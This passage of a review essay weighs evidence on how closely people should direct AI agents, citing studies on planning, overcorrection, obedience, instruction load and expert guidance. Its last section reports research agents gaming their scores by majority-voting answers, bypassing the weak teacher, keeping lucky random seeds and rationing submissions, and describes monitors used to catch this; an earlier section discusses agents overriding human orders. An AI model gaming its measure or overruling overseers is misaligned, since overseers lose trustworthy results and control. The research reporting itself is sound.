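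The researchers tested an agent alone and with two kinds of expert help. In the first, the expert read a log of the agent's actions and advised the agent directly. In the second, a language model questioned the expert and turned the answers into a plan.

| | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Expert's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64% | 10% | None |
| Expert reads the log | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
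| Model questions the expert | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

Expert help made a large difference on the hard tasks. The advantage of questioning the expert over passing the advice on directly is less certain. If the 15 tasks were divided evenly between three levels of difficulty, each success rate comes from 50 attempts, and a gap of 14 points could be due to chance. Questioning had a larger effect on the expert's time, which it cut by about three-quarters. This approach resembles the forecasting experiments in which companies asked planners what they knew and left the final calculation to an algorithm.

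The researchers also varied how many times in a row the agent could fail before it called the expert. On the harder task of making a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Success fell sharply only when the limit went above three. On the easier task of making a wooden sword, the agent succeeded every time with limits of up to five.

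Waiting for a few failures therefore saved most of the expert's time on the hard task, apparently without much loss of success. Waiting helped because the agent could sometimes solve the problem on a later attempt, but if it tried for too long, it could get into a situation it could not recover from. This differs from neglect benevolence in robot swarms, where waiting helps because the machines are still settling.

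The best limit depends on the agent. This agent didn't know some basic rules of the game, and a newer model would probably need less help with them. The newer model would still need an expert for facts it couldn't find or work out, such as the online shop's unwritten rule about when staff may issue refunds.

### Working alongside an agent

Some systems let people contribute throughout the work instead of waiting to be asked. Collaborative Gym is an environment for studying this kind of collaboration, where a person and an agent work together on tasks such as planning a trip, analysing a table of data or writing about related research. In experiments there, agents working with people often did better than fully autonomous ones.

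That finding is compatible with the evidence against directing an agent's method, because a collaborator can also help by explaining the goal. Kim and colleagues analysed records of real people using Collaborative Gym with agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted requirements, defined as the smallest conditions that someone could check in the finished work, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. The agents contributed only 5% of the requirements in writing, 6% in data analysis and 18% in planning, and the people supplied nearly all the rest.

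An autonomous agent can't plan for a traveller's wish to rest after lunch unless someone tells it. At least part of the benefit of collaboration probably comes from messages about such requirements, which tell the agent what would count as a good result. To find out whether directing the agent's method also helped, researchers would have to give the autonomous agent the same requirements at the start.

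People find it harder to give useful direction when they haven't followed the work. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All of them struggled to work out what an agent had decided and why. The interviews covered finished runs, but someone who returns halfway through a long run faces much the same problem. They may tell the agent to try an approach it has already ruled out.

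Designers have built tools to keep people better informed. Suh and colleagues describe two of them. Cocoa lets a researcher and an agent write a plan together and take turns carrying it out. Magentic-UI lets users work alongside a web agent and includes safeguards on the agent's actions. Both are meant for a person who stays present, so they take up the attention that a long autonomous run is supposed to save.

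### The "intervention penalty"

Frequent interruptions might harm an agent's work even when each message is sensible. *The Intervention Penalty* (2026) proposes that human checkpoints harm the work of coding agents in this way, much as micromanagement harms the work of employees. The researchers express the penalty mathematically and explore it in a simulation. They find that how often people intervene may predict worse results more strongly than the remaining differences in the agents' ability do, and they argue for letting capable agents govern themselves within a set structure.

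A simulation that assumes interruptions lower an agent's score can't show that they do. Suppose, for example, that a simulated agent's score equals its ability minus two points for every interruption. Ability has a standard deviation of 4 points across agents, and the number of interruptions varies independently with a standard deviation of 3. Interruptions then contribute (2 × 3)² = 36 to the variance of the scores and ability contributes 4² = 16, so interruptions account for 69% of the variance because of the assumed two-point penalty.

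This result follows entirely from the programmer's choice to subtract two points for each interruption, so it isn't evidence against interrupting real agents. If the programmer had chosen zero, interruptions would account for none of the variation. If each interruption had added two points, they would still account for 69% of it, but interrupting as often as possible would give the best scores. A simulation like this can help a company estimate the total effect of a known penalty across thousands of tasks, but only data from real agents can show whether there is a penalty and how large it is.

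Fieldwork can show what people do when they steer an agent. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied oversight in scientific settings and treat steering as one of three main practices, along with monitoring an agent in real time and auditing its work afterwards. But people tend to interrupt when something is already going wrong, so comparing interrupted and uninterrupted runs in records of real use could be misleading about the effect of steering.

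Suppose a coding agent left alone would succeed in 90% of its smooth runs and 30% of its troubled ones. An engineer interrupts only the troubled runs and raises their success rate to 50%. The company's records would show 50% success with interruptions and 90% without, even though the interruptions helped. Only a comparison of similar runs with and without interruptions, ideally assigned at random, would show the 20-point gain.

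## Why can directing the method make outcomes worse?

Directing an agent's method can do harm in at least five ways. A plan written in advance leaves out what the agent learns while working. An overseer who corrects every result may be reacting to chance. An agent may try to carry out an order that is mistaken or impossible. A person can make only so many decisions an hour, so the agent may have to wait for them. A long list of instructions may leave a language model less able to solve the problem.

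Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. If the six-step procedure for the payment test fails, the engineer may have settled on a diagnosis too early, or the agent may have noticed the real fault and followed the steps anyway. The most useful experiments change one thing and hold the rest constant, and researchers have done more of them for some mechanisms than for others.

### Early commitment

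Suppose a plan has five steps, and its writer has a 90% chance of choosing each one correctly for the situation the agent will meet. If the steps are independent and all five must be right, the plan's chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Now suppose the agent may change steps that don't fit, and that it successfully repairs 80% of them. Each step then works with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, so the task succeeds with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The original plan is the same in both cases, so the 31-point gain comes entirely from letting the agent depart from it. With twenty steps, the fixed plan would succeed 12% of the time and the repaired one 67%.

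An agent with this freedom may also replace good steps with bad ones. If it does this to a fraction d of the good steps, each step works with probability 0.9(1 − d) + 0.08. When d is more than about 9%, this probability is below 0.9, and the agent would do better to follow the plan.

*AEROS* (2026) compared two kinds of planning on a robot system under identical random conditions. In one, the planner wrote a complete plan and the robot carried it out without changes. In the other, the planner looked at the situation again after every step. A wrapper failed to line up 30% of the time. Over 100 trials, the fixed plan succeeded 70% of the time, while the revised plan always succeeded but took about 15% more robot actions.

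That experiment isolates the effect of early commitment, but the size of the effect follows almost directly from the failure rate the researchers chose. If the wrapper had failed to line up in 5% of trials, the fixed plan would presumably have succeeded in about 95% of them.

Tasks on websites better show how often real work forces a change of plan. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) reports that a planner trained to revise its plans completed 53.94% of the tasks in the WebArena-Lite benchmark, 10.31 percentage points more than a version that planned only once. The revising planner also had extra training data, which may account for some of the gain. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), an agent playing a game completed only 20% of its own plans within 15 steps. It replaced another 41% for what a language model judged to be good reasons, such as meeting a monster or finding a new resource. A plan written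 by someone outside the game would probably not have lasted any longer.

Other results count against a general rule that agents should replan. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) found that web agents with fixed plans solved tasks more consistently than agents that planned as they went. The latter often repeated actions, lost track of their progress, or marked parts of the task as finished too early. This resembles the case where an agent spoils too many good steps. However, the fixed-plan agents also had a separate planner, so the comparison changed two things.

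Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of a plan. The standard plan helped the agent resolve more issues, and periodic reminders of it could help further. But the agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, and adding relevant phases early in the work sometimes lowered performance, particularly when the phases didn't match how the model tended to solve problems.

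The harm therefore depends on how good the plan is and how much it leaves open. If early commitment is the cause, a fixed plan should do the most harm when the work is unpredictable and little when it is routine. Research is unpredictable, so this explanation fits the experience of Wen and colleagues, whose agents did worse with a fixed workflow. If a fixed plan did as much harm on routine tasks, the harm would need another explanation.

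### Overcorrection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality control, used a funnel experiment to show what happens when people adjust a process that is already stable. Someone drops marbles through a funnel hung over a target. If nobody moves the funnel, the marbles scatter a little at random but land in a cluster around the target. In one version, the person measures each miss and moves the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction.

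Let e(t) be the random error of marble t and x(t) the distance from the target at which it lands. The first marble lands at e(1), so the person moves the funnel to −e(1). The second lands at x(2) = e(2) − e(1). Moving the funnel back by that amount puts it at −e(1) − e(2) + e(1), which is −e(2). The same thing happens after every drop, so the funnel's position always depends on the last random error, and

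x(t) = e(t) − e(t−1)

If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of x(t) is σ² + σ² = 2σ². The adjustments double the variance and increase the standard deviation by 41%. In the forecasting example, a manager's adjustments likewise added their own variance unless they offset the algorithm's errors.

Suppose an agent writes product descriptions that average the requested 200 words, with a standard deviation of 20. An editor sees one with 230 words and tells the agent to make the next one 30 words shorter. If the editor corrects every deviation this way and the agent complies exactly, the standard deviation rises to 28. The editor may well conclude that the agent needs closer supervision.

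Correction makes sense when the error is systematic. If the funnel hangs a distance b to one side of the target, leaving it alone gives a mean squared miss of b² + σ². Adjusting after every drop still gives 2σ², which is better if b is larger than σ. But moving the funnel only once, by the average miss over ten drops, gives 1.1σ² from then on. Likewise, an overseer can often do better by looking at several results before changing an instruction.

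The mathematics of overcorrection is certain, but there is little evidence that people overseeing AI agents overcorrect. Rapid replanning lowered the performance of simulated drone teams, and a swarm can perform better if its operator waits before giving a new command, an effect called neglect benevolence. Neither finding isolates overcorrection as the cause, because a new command can also disrupt machines that are still settling, even if their behavior isn't random.

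Overcorrection leaves a pattern in the errors that researchers could look for. In the funnel experiment, each miss has a correlation of −0.5 with the one before, because the same random error enters both with opposite signs. If an agent's errors alternated like this under correction and stopped alternating when the overseer stopped correcting, overcorrection would be a good explanation. If the errors drifted steadily in one direction without correction, the overseer would be right to intervene.

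### Obedience to mistaken orders

An agent that follows every order can't do better than the orders allow. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this in a model where a human supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The two share a goal, but the robot has to work out from the orders what the human values.

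Each action a has a list of features φ(a), such as the price and length of a flight. Its value is θ·φ(a), where θ is a list of weights that describe how much the human cares about each feature. The human knows θ but sometimes orders the wrong action. The probability of ordering action a is proportional to

exp(θ·φ(a) / β)

The human almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and orders almost at random when β is very large. With β = 2 and two actions whose values differ by 2, the human orders the better one 73% of the time.

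Milli and colleagues compared a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the human's preferences, θ, from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best given that estimate. They proved that if the second robot uses the average of θ given the evidence, it never does worse in expectation than the obedient robot, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. Over time, it learns to follow only the orders that are right. Its possible advantage is larger when the human makes more mistakes, but it also learns more slowly from their orders.

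For example, an agent might learn from fifty bookings that a traveller will pay about $40 to save an hour. One day the traveller picks a flight that is slower and more expensive than another on the list. An obedient agent books it, while an agent that acts on the preferences it has learned treats the choice as a mistake.

The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Suppose the traveller has a bad knee and avoids airports with long walks, but the agent considers only price and time. It will mistake sensible choices for errors and overrule them. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. A robot with these extra features eventually did better than one that always obeyed, and it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct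 model.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. A robot that estimates θ by maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the orders most probable. It should agree with nearly any first order, because some set of weights nearly always makes that order the best choice. The robot can therefore obey for a trial period, check how many of those orders its model could explain, and keep obeying if the model explains too few. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

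The model treats human mistakes as random slips. An engineer who mistakenly believes that the time limit is too short will give the same order every time, and a robot that learns from those orders could conclude that the engineer likes long time limits. The proof shows that blind obedience makes outcomes worse, but it doesn't establish how much worse they would be for a coding agent.

A user's mistaken beliefs seem to affect coding agents. People who report software faults often add their own theory of the cause. According to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), agents frequently follow such theories when they are plausible but wrong, even though the agents could check them against the code. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar similarly warns that Claude will follow overly specific instructions even when a change of approach may be more appropriate.

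### Orders that can't be carried out

An agent might follow a bad order because it puts obedience first, or because it hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. An experiment in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish these causes. It used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. One language model, the planner, sets short-term goals. Another, the actor, chooses the moves and can return a goal to the planner for revision.

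The researchers took 300 positions and gave the actor a goal that a search program had verified as either achievable or blocked. They sampled eight responses for each position and condition. In some conditions, the actor received accurate facts about the board that Claude Opus 5, a stronger or comparable model, had read from the same position. The table shows how often the actor returned a blocked goal, and how often its first move towards an achievable goal brought that goal closer.

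| Actor | Blocked goal returned, no facts | Blocked goal returned, with facts | Useful first move, no facts | Useful first move, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.4% | 94.5% | 69.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.0% | 91.0% | 39.2% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.9% | 84.8% | 48.7% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 80.9% |

Without the facts, the actors almost never returned an impossible goal. Irrelevant text of the same length and a description of the board with random contents both made little difference, so the improvement came from the accurate facts. With the same kind of information, the two GPT models also made useful moves towards more than 90% of the achievable goals, so they hadn't simply become more cautious.

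This is evidence against pure obedience as the explanation, at least for the stronger models, which sent a goal back once they had correct information about the board. A planner who wants the actor to object to bad orders may therefore do better to give it facts than to tell it to be less obedient.

Misreading the board may be less of a problem for agents that work with text. Replacing screenshots with written descriptions cut the rate at which a GPT-5.6-sol planner and actor disagreed about the board from 41.6% to 2.5%. A coding agent reads its files as text, but it can still miss a fact in a file it never opens.

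The goals in this experiment were also impossible, which is the easiest kind of mistake to report. The agent can carry out the engineer's order to raise the time limit, however, without meeting any obstacle. It would have to look at the payment problem more broadly to see that the change doesn't help.

Li and colleagues also compared a model working alone with the same model taking directions from a copy of itself, the planner. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 83.8% of Sokoban runs alone and 79.4% with a planner. In MiniGrid, a second set of grid puzzles, it succeeded in 54.5% of runs alone and 53.1% with a planner. The planner and the actor shared one limit on calls, so planning left fewer calls for moves. But when the two copies compared their readings of the board and discussed any contradictions, under the same limit, they succeeded in 92.1% of Sokoban runs and 62.6% of MiniGrid runs. Much of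 the problem with direction in these puzzles was that the planner and the actor understood the board differently.

### Limited human attention

Every decision that an overseer reserves can hold up the agent. The delay grows faster than the number of decisions, because questions queue while the overseer is busy with others. If questions arrive at random and an average decision takes s minutes, a standard formula gives the average time until an answer as

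s / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the overseer's time that the questions take up.

Suppose a group of agents sends an engineer 54 questions an hour, and each takes a minute on average to answer. The engineer is busy 90% of the time, and an agent waits an average of ten minutes for an answer. If the agents ask half as many questions, the wait falls to under two minutes. The formula behind these figures overstates the delay for a small group, because an agent that is already waiting can't ask another question, but the wait still rises steeply as the engineer's spare time shrinks.

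Wang and colleagues' Minecraft experiment comes close to isolating this demand on the expert's time, because they varied how soon the agent called the expert. On the harder task, letting the agent fail a few times before calling saved most of the expert's time. The foraging swarms are a more extreme case, because they needed more commands than a person could give.

It is harder to show that deciding often tires people enough to make their decisions worse. Participants who edited an agent's plan and joined in its execution reported a higher mental workload, but people can work harder without making more mistakes. A better test would be to give overseers equally difficult decisions throughout a long session and measure whether their accuracy fell. If it didn't, fatigue would be a weak argument against close supervision, though agents would still have to wait for people to decide.

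Delay also matters less if an agent has other work to do. Anthropic's guide suggests telling Claude that if an unexpected case forces it to depart from the plan, it should choose the conservative option, record the departure in a file and continue. The human reviews the decision when convenient. This saves waiting time, but a wrong choice early on could affect everything that follows.

### Instruction load

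Language models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions rises. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve requirements for a short text, such as avoiding the letter "e", writing exactly three paragraphs, and using no word longer than eight letters. A program checked every answer. With k requirements, the average chance of meeting any one of them was close to

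72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

With eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, had less than a 50% chance of meeting every requirement when given seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Asking the models to plan before writing didn't help. Letting them correct their work, or make five attempts, allowed them to handle only one or two more requirements before falling below 50%.

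Part of this collapse is arithmetic. A model that has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of seven requirements will meet all seven only 48% of the time, even if none makes the others harder. The fall from 72% to 41% on individual requirements is better evidence that adding requirements makes each one harder to meet, since Vasileva checked that the longer lists didn't contain harder requirements.

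Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, removed most of the remaining differences between instructions. Each rule required GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Across 642,430 replacements, the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. A single figure for a model's capacity would therefore be misleading, because the number of rules it can follow depends on how often it has to apply them.

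Coding agents receive more varied rules. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models programming tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, spread across places such as the system prompt, project files and the user's messages. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules that applied. They were 3.6 to 7.4 points less reliable on rules that opposed their default behavior.

Instructions about method that match the agent's habits add to the load without changing much, and the agent is more likely to break the ones meant to change its behaviour. However, the experiment didn't vary the number of rules, so it doesn't show how many of the failures were due to load. A language model also did most of the scoring, and such judges can pass answers that break the rules. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which a judge model credited 66% of answers with following all ten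 instructions, while a program credited 21%.

Models also generally complied less well with longer real-world instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), where the agent instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. But people tend to write more instructions for more complicated work, so the tasks themselves may account for some of the decline.

### Does the load affect the task itself?

*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that as the number of style instructions increased, models became less likely to write code that passed every test and followed every instruction. But that measure combines failed tests with broken style rules, and the engineer may not care about a broken formatting rule if the payment test passes.

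In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions interfere with solving a problem even when a correct answer can satisfy them. They took problems a model had already solved and turned features of each correct answer, such as its length, keywords or method, into instructions. They then gave the model each problem again with five of these instructions added. The model's earlier answer already met these instructions, so in principle its performance should not have changed.

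Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the problems on average, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%. In a separate test with only one added instruction, the smaller models kept 84.1% of their successes when told to use the method they had already used, and 77.2% when given an instruction about length. Method instructions did harm, but less than some others, which suggests that adding an instruction matters more than whether it concerns the method.

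These figures overstate the loss, because a model that has solved a problem once may fail if someone rewords it. When the researchers made the mathematics problems longer without adding any instructions, six models kept 95% of their successes on average, compared with 89% when they had the five instructions. Roughly half of the apparent loss for those models therefore came from changing the wording. The effect of length is about as large as the effect of the instructions, although the researchers consider it negligible.

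Some of the other failures were also presentation errors, such as leaving out a unit that the automatic marking required. In others, the model's reasoning was wrong. The models' attention weights on the added instructions were higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. This is consistent with the instructions distracting the models from the problem, but a model that is already having difficulty might also attend more to its instructions.

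The instruction files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested didn't significantly lower coding agents' success rates, which is evidence against a large effect on current agents. The load from such files may be too small to matter, or useful information in the files may have made up for it. An experiment that added harmless but unnecessary method steps to a complete description of the goal could distinguish between these explanations.

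### What happens as agents improve

The number of instructions will probably matter less as models improve. In Vasileva's experiment, GPT-5.2's chance of meeting every requirement fell below 50% at two requirements, and GPT-5.5's at seven. Claude Opus 4.6's fell below 50% at three, and Opus 4.7's at six. However, developers and users may respond to better models by writing longer instructions.

Committing to a plan early should do more harm as agents get better at repairing misfits. In the five-step example, an agent that is free to change the plan succeeds 77% of the time if it can repair half of the misfits, and 98% of the time if it can repair 95% of them. Both agents succeed only 59% of the time if they have to follow the plan exactly, so the fixed plan lowers the success rate by 18 points for the first agent and 38 for the second. Better agents may also help people write better plans,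 which would reduce the harm, but no plan can include facts that nobody has discovered yet.

The harm from overcorrection could grow or shrink as agents become more consistent. A more consistent agent has a smaller σ, so doubling its variance does less damage. But its systematic errors should also shrink, so fewer corrections are worth making. If an overseer keeps correcting at the old rate, more of those corrections will be unnecessary.

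As agents improve, mistaken orders are likely to become a bigger problem for an agent that obeys them, because the overseer's choice of method will more often be worse than the agent's own. Better agents should also notice more of these mistakes, so it matters a lot whether they are allowed to object. The evidence from puzzles mostly concerns stronger models directing weaker ones. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol direct the weaker GPT-5.6-terra, the pair succeeded in 75.1% of Sokoban runs, compared with 66.2% for the weaker model alone and 83.8% for the stronger one alone. Direction helped the weaker model, but the stronger model did better still on its own. The stronger model was the planner in all four of their main pairs, whereas a person directing a more capable agent is in the position of a weaker planner.

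Human attention is the limit least likely to change. Agents can become faster and more numerous, but a person still needs about as long to understand a question and answer it. An engineer who takes a minute over each decision can make at most 60 an hour, however many repairs the agents could otherwise have finished in that time. Shihipar describes Fable as the first model for which the quality of the work depends mainly on how well he can clarify what he wants and what he doesn't yet know. If that becomes common, prescribing steps will take up time the overseer could have spent explaining the goal.

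## When is prescribing the method worth its cost?

Prescribing the method can still be worthwhile when the overseer knows something that the agent can't readily find out, and simply telling the agent isn't enough. It can also be worthwhile when the agent could score well without doing the job properly, and improving the measure of success or adding constraints wouldn't be enough to prevent that.

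There is good evidence that guidance can help agents, but most of the guidance researchers have tested mixes facts with steps. The evidence that controlling an agent's steps prevents cheating comes mainly from small training experiments.

### Guides to unfamiliar websites

An overseer may know, for example, a website's layout when an agent does not. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on 165 tasks involving online shops, a forum, maps and a site for software projects. The agent attempted the tasks with and without written guides, once with a limit of 15 actions and once with a limit of 25.

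The guides described routes through the site, fields to fill in and things to check, but did not give the answers. One task was to find the three best-selling products in January 2023. The steps in its guide were to open the bestsellers report, set the period to a month, enter the dates, run the report and check that it had three rows.

Human reviewers checked the failed runs because the automatic scoring had rejected 9 to 14 correct results in each condition. The table shows the corrected results.

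| Limit on actions | Successes without guides | Successes with guides | Tasks won | Tasks lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 58 | 61 | 8 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 57 | 63 | 20 | 14 | 0.39 |

Neither gain is statistically significant. The agent attempted each task only once in each condition, so some results would have changed between failure and success by chance. The 22 tasks without a guide give a rough idea of how often this happens. With the 15-action limit, the result changed for 2 of them (9%) and for 11 of the 143 tasks with a guide (8%), so most of the changes at that limit could be due to chance.

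The individual cases still show how a guide can help or mislead. One guide gave the correct page for adding two people to a software project, and the agent succeeded only with that guide. Another task asked for the token that gives access to a news feed, but the guide led the agent to a page for a different kind of token. In a third task, the agent followed the guide and entered the dates for a February sales report, then stopped without running the report. Guides helped most with tasks that required changing something on a site, where successes rose from 11 to 16, but successes fell from 20 to 18 on tasks that only required looking something up.

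On the 20 tasks that the agent solved only with a guide, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9. This overstates the time that guides save, because the unguided agent failed all of these tasks, and failing agents often keep trying until they reach the limit, as this one did on seven of the 20.

A guide that helps only a little can still be worth writing if people use it often enough. At the rate in the 25-action test, guides would prevent six failures in every 165 uses. If an employee needs ten minutes to fix each failure, a guide that took an hour to write would save that much time over 165 uses. It wouldn't be worth writing for a task that comes up twice a year.

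### Guidance for hospital paperwork

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) simulates the systems that hospital staff use to ask insurers for approval, appeal refused claims and order medical equipment. It tested agents on 135 tasks, either with only a description of the task or with added guidance about the systems.

The guidance consistently raised the share of tasks that agents completed, whether the agents saw screenshots or a structured list of the elements on each page. A task counted as complete only if the agent passed all of its checks, of which there were about 12 or 13. Under this rule, raising an agent's chance of passing each of 12 independent checks from 85% to 90% would double the share of tasks it completes, from 14% to 28%.

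Some of the guidance described how the software worked: drop-down menus needed two clicks, documents opened from a button on the right and not from their titles, and going back halfway through a form would lose the agent's work. An agent could learn this by trial and error, but it had a limited number of steps.

Other parts of the guidance prescribed a method, requiring agents to visit the tabs of a patient's record in a fixed order and write down particular codes from each. Some of these visits were labelled "evaluated", so agents could tell what the researchers would score. About a quarter of the benchmark's 1,698 checks tested whether the agent had visited the right screens and retrieved the right information. Part of the gain may therefore have come from telling agents which steps counted towards the score.

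The researchers also wrote complete step-by-step instructions for individual tasks, but used them only to check that the tasks were possible and to produce training examples. They trained Qwen 3.5, an open model, on examples from 100 tasks and tested it on the other 35 without any guidance. Its success rate rose by 23 percentage points to 40%, more than 14 points above Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models without this training. A 23-point gain on 35 tasks is only eight more successes, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a company with many similar tasks could teach an agent a procedure through training and then let the agent adapt it.

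### The value of one sentence

*DetourBench* (2026) tested giving agents a single fact and no steps. Agents had to find the right provisions among many, and the system offered a view of the provisions as they stood on a given date. In one condition, a sentence on the opening page named this view. In the other, the researchers deleted the sentence but left the view available. Four models attempted 40 problems three times in each condition.

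| Model | Used the view, with sentence | Used the view, without | Success, with sentence | Success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-plus | 100% | 5% | 98% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 68% | 69% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87% | 32% | 71% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 2% | 85% | 42% |

Deleting the sentence lowered use of the view by 63 percentage points on average and success by 41 points. Agents also read about three more irrelevant provisions per attempt. Even when an agent succeeded in both conditions, it took a less direct route without the sentence.

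The comparison is unusually clean because only that sentence differed. But each agent could make at most one and a half times as many look-ups as the shortest possible route required. With a higher limit, agents might have found the answer without the view, so the 41 points partly reflect the limit.

The sentence gave the agent information that it would otherwise have had to find by luck, but left it free to decide whether and when to use the view, much as the drone operators chose where to search but not the route.

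### Reusable procedures

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured benefit of procedural guidance. The study tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in fields such as natural science, finance and cybersecurity. In one condition, agents had access to skills written by people with experience in the field. These skills could include scripts, templates and reference material as well as instructions.

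The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Strong models also benefited, with Codex running GPT-5.5 rising from 46.8% to 66.5% and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 from 43.0% to 61.2%. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least. In the experiment that required a plan, by contrast, only the weakest model succeeded more often. The results probably differ because these skills contained specialist knowledge that even strong models lacked.

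The average gain depends heavily on which tasks are included. The researchers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark probably overstates how much skills would help with ordinary work. The ten tasks that benefited most gained 67 points on average and account for nearly half of the total gain, while the other 77 gained about 10 points on average. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points, software engineering tasks 11.6, and mathematics tasks 9.7. Training already gives models a lot of knowledge about software and mathematics, so an expert has less to add.

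Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. After comparing runs, the researchers found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the agent would have used by default, or directed the agent to a program it couldn't debug. These losses were small, however. The largest was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 attempts, so chance could explain some of them.

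Compact skills raised success by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, but the most comprehensive raised it by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for those with fewer. People may write longer guidance for harder tasks, so length may not be the cause. The skills that helped most tended to contain working scripts, details of awkward data sources and output format requirements. An agent can't deduce many of these from general knowledge.

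The benefit also depends on the agent having the right procedure at the right time. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 of the same tasks. The agents did best when they had to load the human-written skills, and substantially worse when they could choose whether to load them and when irrelevant skills were included alongside them.

### Procedures written by models

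Human direction would add little if models could write equally good procedures, but the three agents that Li and colleagues tested could not. When asked to write their own skills before starting each task, the agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while human-written skills raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

Some of the model-written skills were confidently wrong. In other cases, the agent never opened the skill it had written, or writing the skill took effort away from the task. The quality of the instructions therefore explains only part of the result. The result is still consistent with the experience of Wen and colleagues, whose research agents did worse when Claude had written specific ideas in advance.

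People also gave better instructions than AI systems in experiments on writing code for images. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments with 737 participants. They compared human-led, AI-led and mixed groups that produced code by describing what they wanted in ordinary language. Human instructions worked well, but performance often collapsed when AI gave the instructions.

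The effective human instructions were high-level. For example, a person who looks at a picture and asks for longer ears describes the desired result and leaves the code to the model. The study is good evidence that people can be useful in charge of AI systems, but it gives little support for having them dictate the steps.

### Which guidance was about method?

The table separates the facts from the steps in each kind of guidance that people wrote for agents.

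| Source | Facts supplied | Steps prescribed | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DetourBench* | A useful view exists | None | +41 points |
| Gan and colleagues | Names of pages, useful search terms | Routes, forms to complete, final checks | +2 to +4 points, not significant |
| Bedi and colleagues | How menus, buttons and documents work | Order of tabs and forms | Higher |
| *SkillsBench* | Data sources, file formats, technical rules | Workflows, some with ready-made scripts | +17 points |

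The changes aren't comparable across rows because the tasks and models differ. Only the first row isolates one kind of content. The other three combine facts and steps, so the benefit could have come entirely from the facts, or the steps could have increased or reduced it.

Sometimes steps are the most practical way to convey a fact. "Set the dates, then run the report" also implies that the report doesn't update by itself. A specialist may know that a procedure works without being able to explain why, and can then offer only the steps. If the specialist can explain, it is usually safer to include the reason, because an agent that knows why it has to run the report can adapt if the button for running it moves.

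### When the agent can game the measure

An overseer who gives an agent only a goal relies on the measure of success, which the agent can exploit. Wen and colleagues found that Anthropic's research agents, described earlier, sometimes raised their scores without making progress on the research problem. On mathematics questions, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed the weak teacher they were supposed to learn from. Agents also retrained models with many random starting values and kept those that scored best by luck.

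None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers changed the environment to block them, the agents found others. Limiting how often agents could submit results for scoring suppressed the cheating only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With more practical limits, agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

Chen and colleagues protected their measure better. They had a monitoring program approve the code, kept one test secret from the agents, and rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A second monitor searched the records for cheating when the work was over.

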